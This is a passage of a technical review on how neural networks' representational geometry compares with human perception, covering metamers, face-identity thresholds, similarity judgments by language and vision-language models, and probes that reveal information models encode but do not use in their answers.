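The 146,432 directions that leave VGG-16's penultimate layer unaffected do so only for tiny changes, because the Jacobian changes as one moves away from the photograph. Model metamers show how different two inputs can be and still produce nearly the same activations. Feather and colleagues made them by adjusting noise until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural input. At each step, they kept the network's weights fixed and changed the pixels in the direction that brought the activations closer together. They accepted a result only if the activations matched much better than those for random pairs of natural inputs, on three measures, and the network assigned both inputs to the same class.

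In a feedforward network, the set of inputs it treats as equivalent can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink. Some of this growth is useful, since a network that recognises dogs should ignore the lighting, but the network may not ignore the same things as people.

In 2023, Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image classifiers into 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6% accuracy. People recognised the metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the original pictures. They were close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words and image networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on pictures with altered textures made no difference.

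The networks also failed to recognise one another's metamers. Those from the late layers of a standard ResNet50 were mostly unrecognisable to other networks. In general, the better other networks recognised a set of metamers, the better people did. Feather and colleagues concluded that, besides the differences its task requires it to ignore, a network ignores many that neither people nor other networks ignore.

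Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Training with random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect. The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Across all the visual networks, robustness to adversarial alterations correlated with recognisability at 0.73, but within a set of 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

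On a map of the chosen layer, a photograph and its metamer lie at almost the same point. A dissimilarity matrix for natural photographs cannot show this, because it doesn't include the metamer. Two networks could have identical matrices for photographs and still be insensitive to entirely different changes in the input. But passing the metamer test proves little, because a network that merely copied its input would pass.

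Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of single networks by matching each image to several networks. They adjusted the image to match each network in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps in total. Networks outside this set recognised 48% of the images matched at early layers, 55% at middle layers and 42% at late layers. In most earlier experiments, the figure for late layers had been below 20%.

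This would be expected if each network ignores different things. But matching four networks also constrains the image more than matching one, which could bring it closer to the original whatever the networks ignore. The results also depended on the type of network. Sets of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, gave recognisable metamers even at late layers. Sets of adversarially trained transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, gave natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues scored the images with networks and image-quality formulas, not human participants, so the scores measure what networks share with one another and only indirectly what they share with people.

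In a larger study, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested whether two networks each ignore the changes to an input that the other ignores. They fitted 80 image networks to scans of two visual areas in eight people's brains, which gave 1,280 models. They grouped the networks into 15 families by architecture and made 9,000 metamers, each matching a whole family's predicted brain responses to an original image. They then measured how well each metamer preserved the other families' predictions. A score of 0 means the predictions for the metamer and the original are identical, and −1 means they differ as much as predictions for two different photographs do on average.

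The average score was −0.087 within a family and −0.413 across families. The advantage within families is unsurprising because the procedure had adjusted the images to match those models. The asymmetry between families is more informative. Metamers made with the VGG family preserved other families' predictions better than other families' metamers preserved VGG's. The MobileNet family showed the opposite pattern.

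Such an asymmetry arises if one model can tell apart every pair of inputs that another can, and some that the other cannot. Its metamers are then also metamers for the other model, but not the reverse. A single number for the similarity of two networks cannot capture this. Ono and colleagues caution that the families contain between one and 15 networks, so some metamers had to satisfy many more models than others, which may explain part of the asymmetry. Their results also concern predicted brain responses, which they did not check against new scans or people's judgements.

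### Asking people whether two faces are the same

With faces, researchers can test a computed space on people over a wider range of differences, from barely different pairs to completely different ones. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (2022), Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues generated 232 pairs of faces from a statistical model of the shape and colouring of 200 scanned heads. The model represents each face as a point, with the average face at the origin. The pairs covered eight distances from the average face and eight angles between the two faces.

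Twenty-six participants arranged the face pairs on a large touchscreen, eight at a time, placing more dissimilar pairs higher up. They also drew a line below which both faces in a pair seemed to show the same person. This gave a graded judgement of dissimilarity and a same-different judgement for every pair.

Distance in the face model predicted the graded judgements well. An S-shaped curve fitted slightly better than a straight line (0.86 against 0.82), which suggests that people graded differences poorly when pairs were very similar or very different. Repeated same-different trials, like those with Morse signals, are therefore likely to be more informative about small differences than a single arrangement.

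People often judged two moderately different faces to be the same person. They could see that the faces differed, but accepted the kind of difference that ageing or a suntan might cause, so their threshold was not a just-noticeable difference. A map built from identity judgements shows how much variation people allow within one person, and its unit of distance can be much larger than the smallest visible change.

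Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 methods of computing distances, including several neural networks. A network trained to recognise faces predicted the judgements best, and its late convolutional layers did better than the layers after them. But several much simpler methods came close, and the methods' predictions correlated with one another at 0.81 on average. Pairs chosen to cover the space evenly were poor at separating the methods. Pairs on which the methods disagree, chosen by an approach like principal distortions, would probably have separated them better.

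Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination*, examined the threshold more closely. They used Arc2Face, a network that generates realistic faces from vectors, to create series of faces that gradually diverged from 240 reference identities. Forty people judged whether pairs from these series showed the same person. The angle between the two faces' vectors alone accounted for 76% of the explainable variance, the part of the variation in the answers that a perfect model could predict.

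The rest was partly systematic, because the threshold depended on the reference face and on the direction in which the face changed, much as the threshold ellipse in the two-pixel example varies in width with direction. Jozwik and colleagues had found only weak evidence of such differences. When 15 of their participants judged new pairs with the same distances and angles, the results correlated with the earlier ones at about 0.77, compared with 0.85 when the same faces were repeated. But the six-month gap before the new test could explain the drop. The two studies also used different spaces, and a direction that is stretched in one need not be stretched in the other.

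The 40 participants also differed from one another, both in how strict they were about answering "same" and in their sensitivity to particular faces. A model that gave each person their own pattern of sensitivity predicted the answers better than one that varied only strictness. A map averaged over many people can therefore differ from every individual's map, and a network that fits the average imperfectly may still fit some participants well.

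## Asking models to compare words and images

Researchers can give language models the same kinds of similarity task that they give people and draw maps from the answers. They can compare a model's map with one drawn from people's answers or, if the model's activations are public, with the distances between those activations. Most studies have only compared models with people, so they don't show whether the maps match anything inside the models.

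### Ratings in six senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The models received only text, so a colour appeared as a code such as #FF0000 (pure red). Each prompt contained three example pairs with similarity scores from human experiments, then a new pair to rate. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair.

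The models' highest correlations with the human data were .92 for pitch, .89 for both colour and loudness, .57 for consonants, .54 for taste and .42 for timbre. The correlation for consonants is high given that two halves of the human data correlated at only .46. The pitch and consonant results are the most convincing, because the researchers collected those human data themselves. The other four data sets came from earlier publications, which may have been in the models' training data.

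GPT-4's explanations of its ratings referred to octaves and harmonic ratios for tones, and to where in the mouth consonants are produced. A model could therefore rate tones an octave apart as similar because its training text covers music theory, regardless of how close its representations of the tones are. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings to map the model's representations, though not for Marjieh and colleagues' main question, which was how much information about perception can be extracted from language. Singh and Chopra later found a colour wheel in the early and middle layers of open models, which makes it more plausible that the ratings reflect internal representations, but they studied different models.

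### One model, several maps

A map should also not depend too much on which task produced it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They drew one map from lists of each item's features, a second from triplets ("which of these two is more similar to the third?") and a third from ratings on a seven-point scale. The human maps agreed well. Any two shared 72% to 96% of their variance, even though Dutch-speaking Belgians listed the features and Americans did the other two tasks.

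GPT-3's map from feature lists shared 78% to 89% of its variance with the human maps, and its map from triplets shared 69% to 82%. But its map from ratings shared only 14% to 51% with the human maps, and less than half with GPT-3's own maps from the other tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggested that a language model may lack the stable core of concepts that people seem to use in every task.

That conclusion seems too strong for these data. The ratings caused most of the disagreement, since GPT-3's other two maps shared 72% of their variance. The human maps also mainly showed a wide gap between tools and reptiles, with little structure within each group, so any task that separates the two groups will produce high agreement. In an early comparison with a model's internal states, the study found that word vectors from GPT-3's hidden layer shared 66% of their variance with its feature-list map,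 but most other pairs of model-derived maps shared half or less.

Later work from the same laboratory showed that some dependence on the task is reasonable. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, used 46 roughly round objects: 25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with similar size ranges in both groups. People judged which of two objects was more like a third, either in kind or in size. Three open models did the same, and also answered a neutral question that mentioned neither property.

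When the models were asked only about "similarity", their maps correlated at .71 to .79 with the human map for kind and at .50 to .57 with the human map for size, so they judged similarity mostly by kind. Asking explicitly about kind gave correlations of .76 to .82 with the human kind map. Asking about size gave correlations of .34 to .63 with the human size map, which was not a consistent improvement over asking about similarity.

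Studdiford and colleagues also tried to steer the models by changing their activations while they answered a neutral question. When the models were steered towards judging by kind, the resulting maps correlated with the human kind map at only .26 to .66, less than the maps from the neutral question without steering. The interventions changed the models' answers, but they didn't reproduce the effect that changing the question has on people.

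### Similarity ratings of rocks

Photographs allow a closer comparison between people and models than colour codes do, because both can judge the same pictures. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Each vision-language model rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers used non-metric scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, rotated and stretched it to fit an earlier map from human ratings, and correlated the rocks' positions in the two maps on each dimension.

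They also used each map to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten types. They used a standard psychological model in which a person compares a new rock with remembered examples and tends to choose the type whose examples are closest. The model has three adjustable numbers besides the map.

| Source of the map | Mean correlation with human dimensions | Variance in human sorting explained |
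|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | – | 83.5% |
| Ratings by GPT-4o | .75 | 89.5% |
| Ratings by Llama 4 Scout | .72 | 86.0% |
| Ratings by Qwen2.5-VL 72B | .76 | 75.7% |
| Ratings by Gemma 3 27B | .69 | 74.4% |
| Activations of a CLIP encoder | .65 | 72.9% |
| Activations of ResNet-50 | .54 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's sorting better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o's map is a less noisy version of the human one, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. When they added five rated properties of the rocks and let the weight of each dimension vary, GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%).

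GPT-4o's ratings contained information about the difference between red and green hues, but scaling them to eight dimensions obscured it. The resulting map seemed to lack this human dimension, with a correlation of only .32. When the researchers allowed the map ten dimensions before rotating it onto the eight human dimensions, the correlation rose to .80.

CLIP and ResNet-50 encode each picture separately, and the researchers then computed the distance between the two encodings. A vision-language model receives both pictures together and can compare them before it answers. Sanders and colleagues suggest that this is why its ratings match people's better. If so, the ratings depend on both the comparison and the representation of each picture, and so does any map drawn from them. The study didn't examine the vision-language models' activations, so it provides evidence about their agreement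 with people but not about their internal distances.

### Word triplets

Triplets avoid the rating scale. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million triplet choices from language and multimodal models about the 1,854 objects that Mahner and colleagues used. The models gave these choices as answers, whereas Mahner and colleagues computed theirs from activations. The resulting maps had 66 interpretable dimensions and were similar, but not identical, to the human map.

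Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, mapped the representations of 77 open models, using 35,000 choices from each model about 128 of these objects. They used choices rather than activations because there is no general rule for deciding which layers of different models to compare with people, and because people and models could then take nearly the same test. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, was the best predictor of a match with the human map and was more important than model size or the amount of training text.

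Studdiford and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' representations. But a model without instruction tuning may just be bad at the task. If it often fails to answer the question, its map will be noisy and match the human map poorly, even if its activations are arranged in a human-like way.

Separating these explanations requires measuring the answers and the activations of the same models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 2,539 triplets of words, each judged by at least 17 people. For the activations, the model's choice was whichever of the other two words had the larger cosine similarity to the target. For the answers, the instruction-tuned models were asked the question in words. Both were scored by agreement with the majority of people, so guessing would give 50%. An average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

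Activations scored about as well in small models as in larger ones, but small models' answers scored much worse. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the activations matched people's judgements on 80% of triplets and the answers on 44%. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 80% and 48%. Only a few per cent of these answers were invalid, so formatting errors don't explain the gap. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, both figures were 82%. The activation scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer of each model, but that can't explain a difference of more than 30 points. A poor map from a small model's answers may therefore reflect a failure of the readout.

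Instruction tuning also raised the activations' agreement with people, from about 66% to 79% in the Qwen 2.5 family but by only one or two points in the Llama models. Both explanations of Studdiford and colleagues' result are therefore partly right, and how much each one explains depends on the model.

When a model's answers and activations each match the majority on 82% of triplets, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 64% of triplets, if they depart from the majority on different ones, to all of them, if they depart on the same ones. For the triplet of "cat", "rat" and "meow", most people said that "meow" was closer to "cat", whereas the activations of every model without instruction tuning placed it closer to "rat". Testing whether a model's answers describe its activations requires comparing the two directly.

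### From choices to a similarity matrix

Schiekiera and colleagues made that comparison in eight open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials, about 12.5 million of them in a forced-choice task and 5 million in free association.

For the forced choices, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns separately for each noun and divided them into 313 groups of at most 16. From each group, the model picked the two words most similar or closely related to the given noun. Many groups contain no close relative of the noun, but the model still has to pick, so its choices also reveal weak similarities, such as whether "dog" is closer to "violin" or to "ceiling". In free association, the model saw only the noun and produced five words of its own. The researchers repeated this 126 times with random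 sampling, so that both tasks gave about the same number of responses per noun.

The forced choices for one noun form a row of 5,000 numbers, with a 1 for each word the model picked and a 0 for the rest. The similarity of two nouns is the cosine of the angle between their rows. It depends on how many picks the nouns share, not only on whether the model picked one for the other. After invalid answers are removed, a row contains about 610 picks. Two rows of random picks would share about 74 words, giving a cosine of .12, while two rows that shared 200 would have a cosine of .33.

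Some words get picked for almost anything, so the researchers first replaced each count by a weight:

weight = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ), or 0 if this is negative

Here P(i, j) is the share of all responses that consist of word j for noun i, P(i) is the share given to noun i, and P(j) is the share that consist of word j. For the forced choices, a picked word's weight is roughly log(5,000/c), where c is the number of nouns for which the model picked that word. A word that the model picked for 50 nouns has a weight of 4.6, and a word that it picked for half of all nouns has a weight of 0.7.

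To get the internal distances, Schiekiera and colleagues extracted each noun's activations at every layer in four settings:

- 50 sentences from the web, with the activations averaged over them
- the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- the instructions for the forced-choice task, without the list of candidates
- the instructions for free association

Leaving out the candidates should make little difference, because they come after the noun in the prompt and these models process text from left to right. The researchers then subtracted the average vector of all the nouns from each noun's vector, because activation vectors in language models tend to point in similar directions, which would otherwise make all the cosines high.

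### How well the answers match the activations

The next table compares the internal similarities with those from five sources. The correlations are averages over models, layers and settings. The other columns give the share of a noun's nearest neighbours in the activations that are also its nearest neighbours in the source. FastText is a set of word vectors learned from large amounts of web text, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

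| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation | 5 nearest neighbours | 200 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | .74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | .43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | .20 | 15% | 21% |
| Free association | .18 | 18% | below 18% |
| BERT | .11 | 16% | 19% |

Forced choice did much better than FastText and BERT, neither of which is based on any of the eight models. Its neighbour overlap is also far above chance, which is 0.1% for five neighbours and 4% for 200. Still, at a correlation of .43, the two sets of similarities share only 18% of their variance, and four of a noun's five nearest neighbours are usually different. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that .43 is 58% of the correlation for the other models' activations, but the shared variance is only 34% as large.

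Free association was almost as good as forced choice at finding the five nearest neighbours, but did worse on larger neighbourhoods and on the similarities as a whole. This is probably because a model produced only about 22 different words for each noun, even after 126 repetitions, compared with about 610 different picks in forced choice. Most pairs of nouns therefore share few responses or none. A pair that shares none has a similarity of zero, whether the nouns are slightly related or unrelated. Rothkopf's Morse data had the same limitation.

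The match also depended on how the researchers extracted the activations. Forced choice correlated at .46 with activations from either set of task instructions but at .35 with the averages over web sentences. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network with the instructions or the question about meaning, and about 72% of the way through with the web sentences. The mean correlation over layers ranged from .55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions to .08 for Qwen 2.5 7B with the web sentences. Someone who has only a model's answers cannot tell which of these cases applies.

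### What is specific to one model

The activations of the other seven models predicted a model's internal similarities much better than its own answers did. Models trained on similar text arrange common nouns in similar ways, so a map built from a model's answers could match its activations without revealing anything specific to that model.

Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by predicting the similarities between a model's internal representations of nouns left out of the fitting. A formula based on FastText, BERT and the other models' activations explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.2.

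The gain from forced choice shows that a model's text answers, even without probabilities, carry some information about its internal geometry that other models do not provide. But the gain is only about 5% of the variance that the other sources left unexplained. A researcher estimating how a closed model arranges common nouns would do better to average the activations of several open models than to ask the closed model millions of questions. The answers are useful mainly for finding where the model differs from the others, and they capture only a small part of that difference.

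The gain also depends on the analysis. It fell to .004 when the researchers did not subtract the average vector, although it remained positive in every model. However, the comparison favours the other models' activations, because the researchers extracted them with the same sentences and prompts as the activations to be predicted. With web sentences, where agreement between models was lower, the gain from behaviour was larger in several models and reached .159 in Gemma 2 9B.

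A model's answers can identify it without revealing much about what is distinctive in its geometry. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of eight models had produced a set of similarities between one noun and 1,000 others. It was right 99.96% of the time when the similarities came from forced choices and 58.7% when they came from free associations. But a habit unrelated to how a model represents nouns, such as preferring words near the start of a list, could also identify it. The small gain in R² is therefore a better measure of what the answers reveal about the activations.

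These results are all correlations. Schiekiera and colleagues propose altering particular activations and checking whether the map built from the answers shifts as predicted. The steering experiments with round objects were a limited test of this kind, and the maps did not shift as intended. The nouns in the larger study were common English words, and even among these the match was weaker for the rarest third (.37) than for the most frequent third (.47).

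## Experiments in which a model's answers and its activations disagree

Schiekiera and colleagues found that language models' choices among nouns matched their activations only loosely, but a correlation can't show why. To find the cause of such mismatches, other researchers have measured answers and activations for the same inputs, and sometimes altered the activations to see whether the answers change.

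### Logarithmic distances without matching answers

Magnitudes are a good test because Weber's finding gives a clear prediction. A model that spaces numbers logarithmically, as in Fechner's formula, should compare 10 with 20 as well as 100 with 200. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B short sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, or 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For both models and all three kinds of magnitude, the distances between activations fitted logarithmic spacing better than even spacing in each of the 16 upper layers, with rank correlations of .68 to .96 across the 96 combinations. For durations, a slightly weaker compression than logarithmic sometimes fitted best.

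Cacioli then asked the models which of two magnitudes was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the numbers differed by 5% and 89% when one was three times the other. Its estimated threshold was a difference of 20%, within the human range of 10% to 25%, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral's overall accuracy was almost as high (75%, compared with Llama's 79%), but it depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, and Mistral's estimated threshold was 53%. For durations and lengths, both models were at chance, with 47% to 50% correct.

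Cacioli concludes that an orderly map of magnitudes doesn't guarantee that a model can compare them. The evidence from durations and lengths is weak, however, because the questions mixed units. Comparing "1 year" with "200 days" requires a conversion, and the activations for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but didn't. The mixed units also weaken the finding about distances. Short durations come in seconds and long ones in days or years, so a network that encoded only the order of the units would produce roughly logarithmic distances.

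The evidence from Mistral also has a problem, because the model's failure to compare numbers seems to depend on the prompt. On plain digits, such as 47 against 83, Mistral scored exactly 50% because it chose by position, and Cacioli infers that it lacks a working readout for comparing numbers. Yet in another of Cacioli's experiments, both models compared digits correctly more than 97% of the time. The version of Llama without instruction tuning is a clearer case. Its map of numbers was as orderly as the tuned version's (correlations of .95 and .94), but it scored 50% because it couldn't follow the instructions.

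### Changing the activations

To find out which layers the answers depend on, Cacioli altered the activations while the models compared numbers, a method called activation patching. At each layer, a fitted linear formula predicted the logarithm of the number from the activations, and its coefficients defined a direction. Cacioli shifted the activations along this direction and along ten random ones, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

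At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, the probability changed by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as with random shifts. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random shifts. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random shifts in an earlier layer and 2.3 times in the layer with the clearest pattern. A researcher who chose the layer with the most orderly map would have picked one that hardly affected Llama's answers, at least along the direction tested.

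The layers have 4,096 units and there were only 26 numbers, so the formula fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. Suppose that one unit's activation is m, the logarithm of the number, another's is 3m, and later layers use only the first unit. The fitted direction points mostly along the second unit because its activation varies more, so a shift of length 1 in the fitted direction changes the first unit by only 0.32. Cacioli checked that the main direction in which the activations varied followed the logarithm of the number, but that is also true in this example.

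A shift along a straight line can also fail if the network encodes magnitude along a curve or spreads it over several directions. The model may also have already compared the numbers and passed on the result by layer 23, so changing the numbers' own activations there would come too late to affect its answer.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that whether shifting a model's activations changes its answer can depend on how the direction of the shift is computed. They tried to make three vision-language models report the wrong colour for an object in a photograph by removing the part of the activations along the direction for the true colour and adding the same amount along the direction for another. With directions taken from trained classifiers, this worked in 3.7% of attempts in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3,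 and in 61% in InternVL2.5. It worked in 85% to 96% of attempts when they instead computed each colour's direction by averaging the activations for that colour and subtracting the overall average. A failed shift along a fitted direction, as at Llama's layer 23, is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the map in that layer.

### Thresholds for pairs of images

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly an image must change before a vision-language model reports a difference. They assembled 489,065 test images from 21,598 originals, most of them altered in 50 steps of increasing strength, or 100 for JPEG compression. The model received an original and an altered copy and answered a question such as whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast. The threshold was the start of the first run of three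 consecutive "yes" answers. A separate language model rejected any "yes" that the model's explanation contradicted. The model judged each pair only once, so these thresholds don't correspond to a fixed detection rate such as 75%.

The table gives average thresholds, in steps, for people and 4 of the 20 models. "None" means the model didn't reach a threshold within the range.

| Alteration | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
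|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.87 | None |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 5.50 | None |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 25.46 | 46.67 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 29.42 | None |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 29.63 | None |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 97.19 | None |

The GPT-4o version tested is from November 2024 and the open models date from August 2024 to January 2025, so the figures describe models about two years old. GPT-4o and Gemini had thresholds close to people's for blur and camera angle and detected weaker JPEG compression than people did, but their thresholds for a text watermark were more than ten times as high as people's. Unlike the models, the 12 human participants looked for the weakest alteration that made the image visibly flicker, which probably makes small changes easier to notice than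 comparing two still images.

Some high thresholds result mainly from invalid answers rather than poor vision. Several of the smaller models, including the whole DeepSeek-VL2 family, gave invalid answers more than 80% of the time, often because the answers were incomplete. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's results are therefore poor evidence about what it encodes.

### Three reasons for answering "same"

A model may call two different images the same because it didn't encode the difference, because it encoded the difference but its readout doesn't use it, or because the question didn't ask about that kind of difference. In Chen and colleagues' tests, naming the type of alteration in the question lowered the thresholds of four models by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient).

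If a more specific question doesn't change the answer, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct answer from the activations, and test it on new pairs. If the probe fails on the activations for the images, this suggests that the network hasn't encoded the difference. If it succeeds on those but fails on the activations from which the model produces its answer, the information didn't reach the later activations. If it succeeds on both and the model still answers wrongly, the readout is the likely cause.

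The probe has to be able to compare the two inputs. Suppose one unit is 1 if the shape in the first image is red and −1 if it is green, and another unit encodes the colour in the second image the same way. The colours match when both activations have the same sign, but no weighted sum of the two separates matching pairs from the rest, so a linear probe would fail even though the network encodes both colours perfectly. Researchers could instead give the probe the distance between the two images' activations, or use activations from after the model has compared the images.

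In an early example, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision language models are blind* that GPT-4o was right only 76% of the time when judging whether two circles touched or overlapped, while probes on the image encoders of two small open models were right at least 99.47% of the time.

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found an extreme case with pictures of dotted surfaces, whose slant is visible only in how the dots change across the picture. When asked for the slant in 400 such pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three different answers, so a map built from them would have only three points. Yet a linear formula fitted to the activations that enter its language model predicted the slants with an R² of 0.83 and gave more than 330 different values. The formula had the advantage of being fitted to 2,000 labelled pictures. After the researchers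 trained the model itself on labelled pictures, its average error fell from 48 degrees to less than 5.

### Comparing names instead of pictures

Some researchers think that vision-language models judge sameness more by what pictures show than by how they look. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave models pairs of pictures in which the second was a rotated copy of either the first or a different picture. The models rarely mistook a different picture for a rotated copy of the first, but they often failed to recognise true copies. The table gives the share of true copies they recognised.

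| Model | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on semantic labels. A model can recognise a dog in both photographs, but it has no label for an unfamiliar character. The models were also better at judging whether two images contained the same object than whether one was a rotated version of the other.

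The decline across the table has other possible causes, though. The researchers rotated the photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees but the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. Familiarity didn't always help, since GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotated printed English letters and 39% of handwritten ones. Part of the difficulty may arise in the image encoder, before the language model is involved. In the four image encoders that Qiu and colleagues tested, the vectors for a character and its rotated copy generally became less similar as the angle grew.

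*VLMs Need Words* (2026) attributes failures on fine visual detail to a lack of names, finding that models match shapes and faces much better when they can name them. In one test, Qwen3-VL-2B matched nameless squiggles in 29% of trials, while a readout from its activations reached 74%. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the readout used the known locations of the shapes, whereas the model had to find them.

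### Where the comparison breaks down

Zhang therefore trained probes only on the activations from which the model produces its answer. In these tests, the first image has one marked location and the second has four candidates labelled A to D, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The correct candidate is an exact copy of a shape, the same point in another photograph of the same scene, or the corresponding part of a different object, such as the left ear of another cat. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

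| What the model has to match | Model's answers | Probe at the answer position | Readout given the locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| The same point in two photographs | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Corresponding parts of different objects | 44% | 43% | 60% |

For exact copies, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the model doesn't use it to answer. The probe was still 21 points ahead of the model's answers after a correction for the model's preferences among the four letters. For shapes with familiar names, the gap was 19 points. Names improved both the answers and the probe, so they don't explain the gap. The perfect score in the last column is uninformative because the copies are identical down to the pixel, which makes them easy to match before the language model processes them.

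With different objects, the information about which parts correspond is lost earlier. The activations for the images contain it, but at the answer position the probe does no better than the model.

Qwen3-VL-8B encodes each image separately, so it can compare them only in its language model. There, components called attention heads let the activations at one position draw on those at earlier positions. Zhang identified 32 heads through which the candidates in the second image draw on the first image. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image reduced accuracy from 41% to 24% (about chance) on exact copies and from 76% to 44% on points in the same scene. Similar changes to other sets of heads reduced accuracy by less than 4 points. With exact copies, the correct candidate directed ten times as much attention to the marked location as the wrong ones did on average. With different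 objects, it directed only 1.3 times as much, partly because the marker also attracted attention from the wrong candidates.

Zhang then trained only these heads, changing about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 pairs of different objects. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 43% to 71%. In InternVL3.5-8B, where Zhang trained 16 heads, it rose from 35% to 61%. Accuracy at matching points in the same scene also improved, from 78% to 93% in Qwen, although Zhang had not trained the heads on that task. In InternVL, however, accuracy on exact copies of squiggles fell from 53% to 37%.

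Most of this improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads, since training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 68% and 58%. Another experiment is better evidence for the role of the 32 heads. Zhang trained small additions to the weights in every layer of Qwen, then copied only the 32 heads' new attention patterns into the original model. This recovered 35% to 51% of the improvement, but copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%.

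The cause of the failure on exact copies is still unknown. When Zhang deleted or amplified the part of the activations that the probe reads, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A probe can therefore find a correct answer in the activations even when the model's output does not depend on what the probe reads.

### Wrong answers with the evidence encoded

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many of a model's errors occur even though it has encoded the right information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. One probe converts the activations for each part of an image into a ranking of words and checks, for example, whether "yellow" ranks above other colours at the object's location. A second probe checks whether the activations represent the object itself. Together,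 the probes detected the necessary evidence in the activations for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since a probe can also detect evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound on the share of wrong answers in which the model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it. For example, the probe might find no evidence in 16% of wrong answers, and in 70% after the researchers add noise to the object. If the probe finds none at least as often when the evidence is missing as when it is noisy, then evidence is missing in at most 16/70, or 23%, of the wrong answers. With the measured rates, the lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

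The assumption behind the bound can fail when one property predicts another. If the activations encode a banana but not its colour, "yellow" may still rank high, and the probe will wrongly count the colour as encoded.

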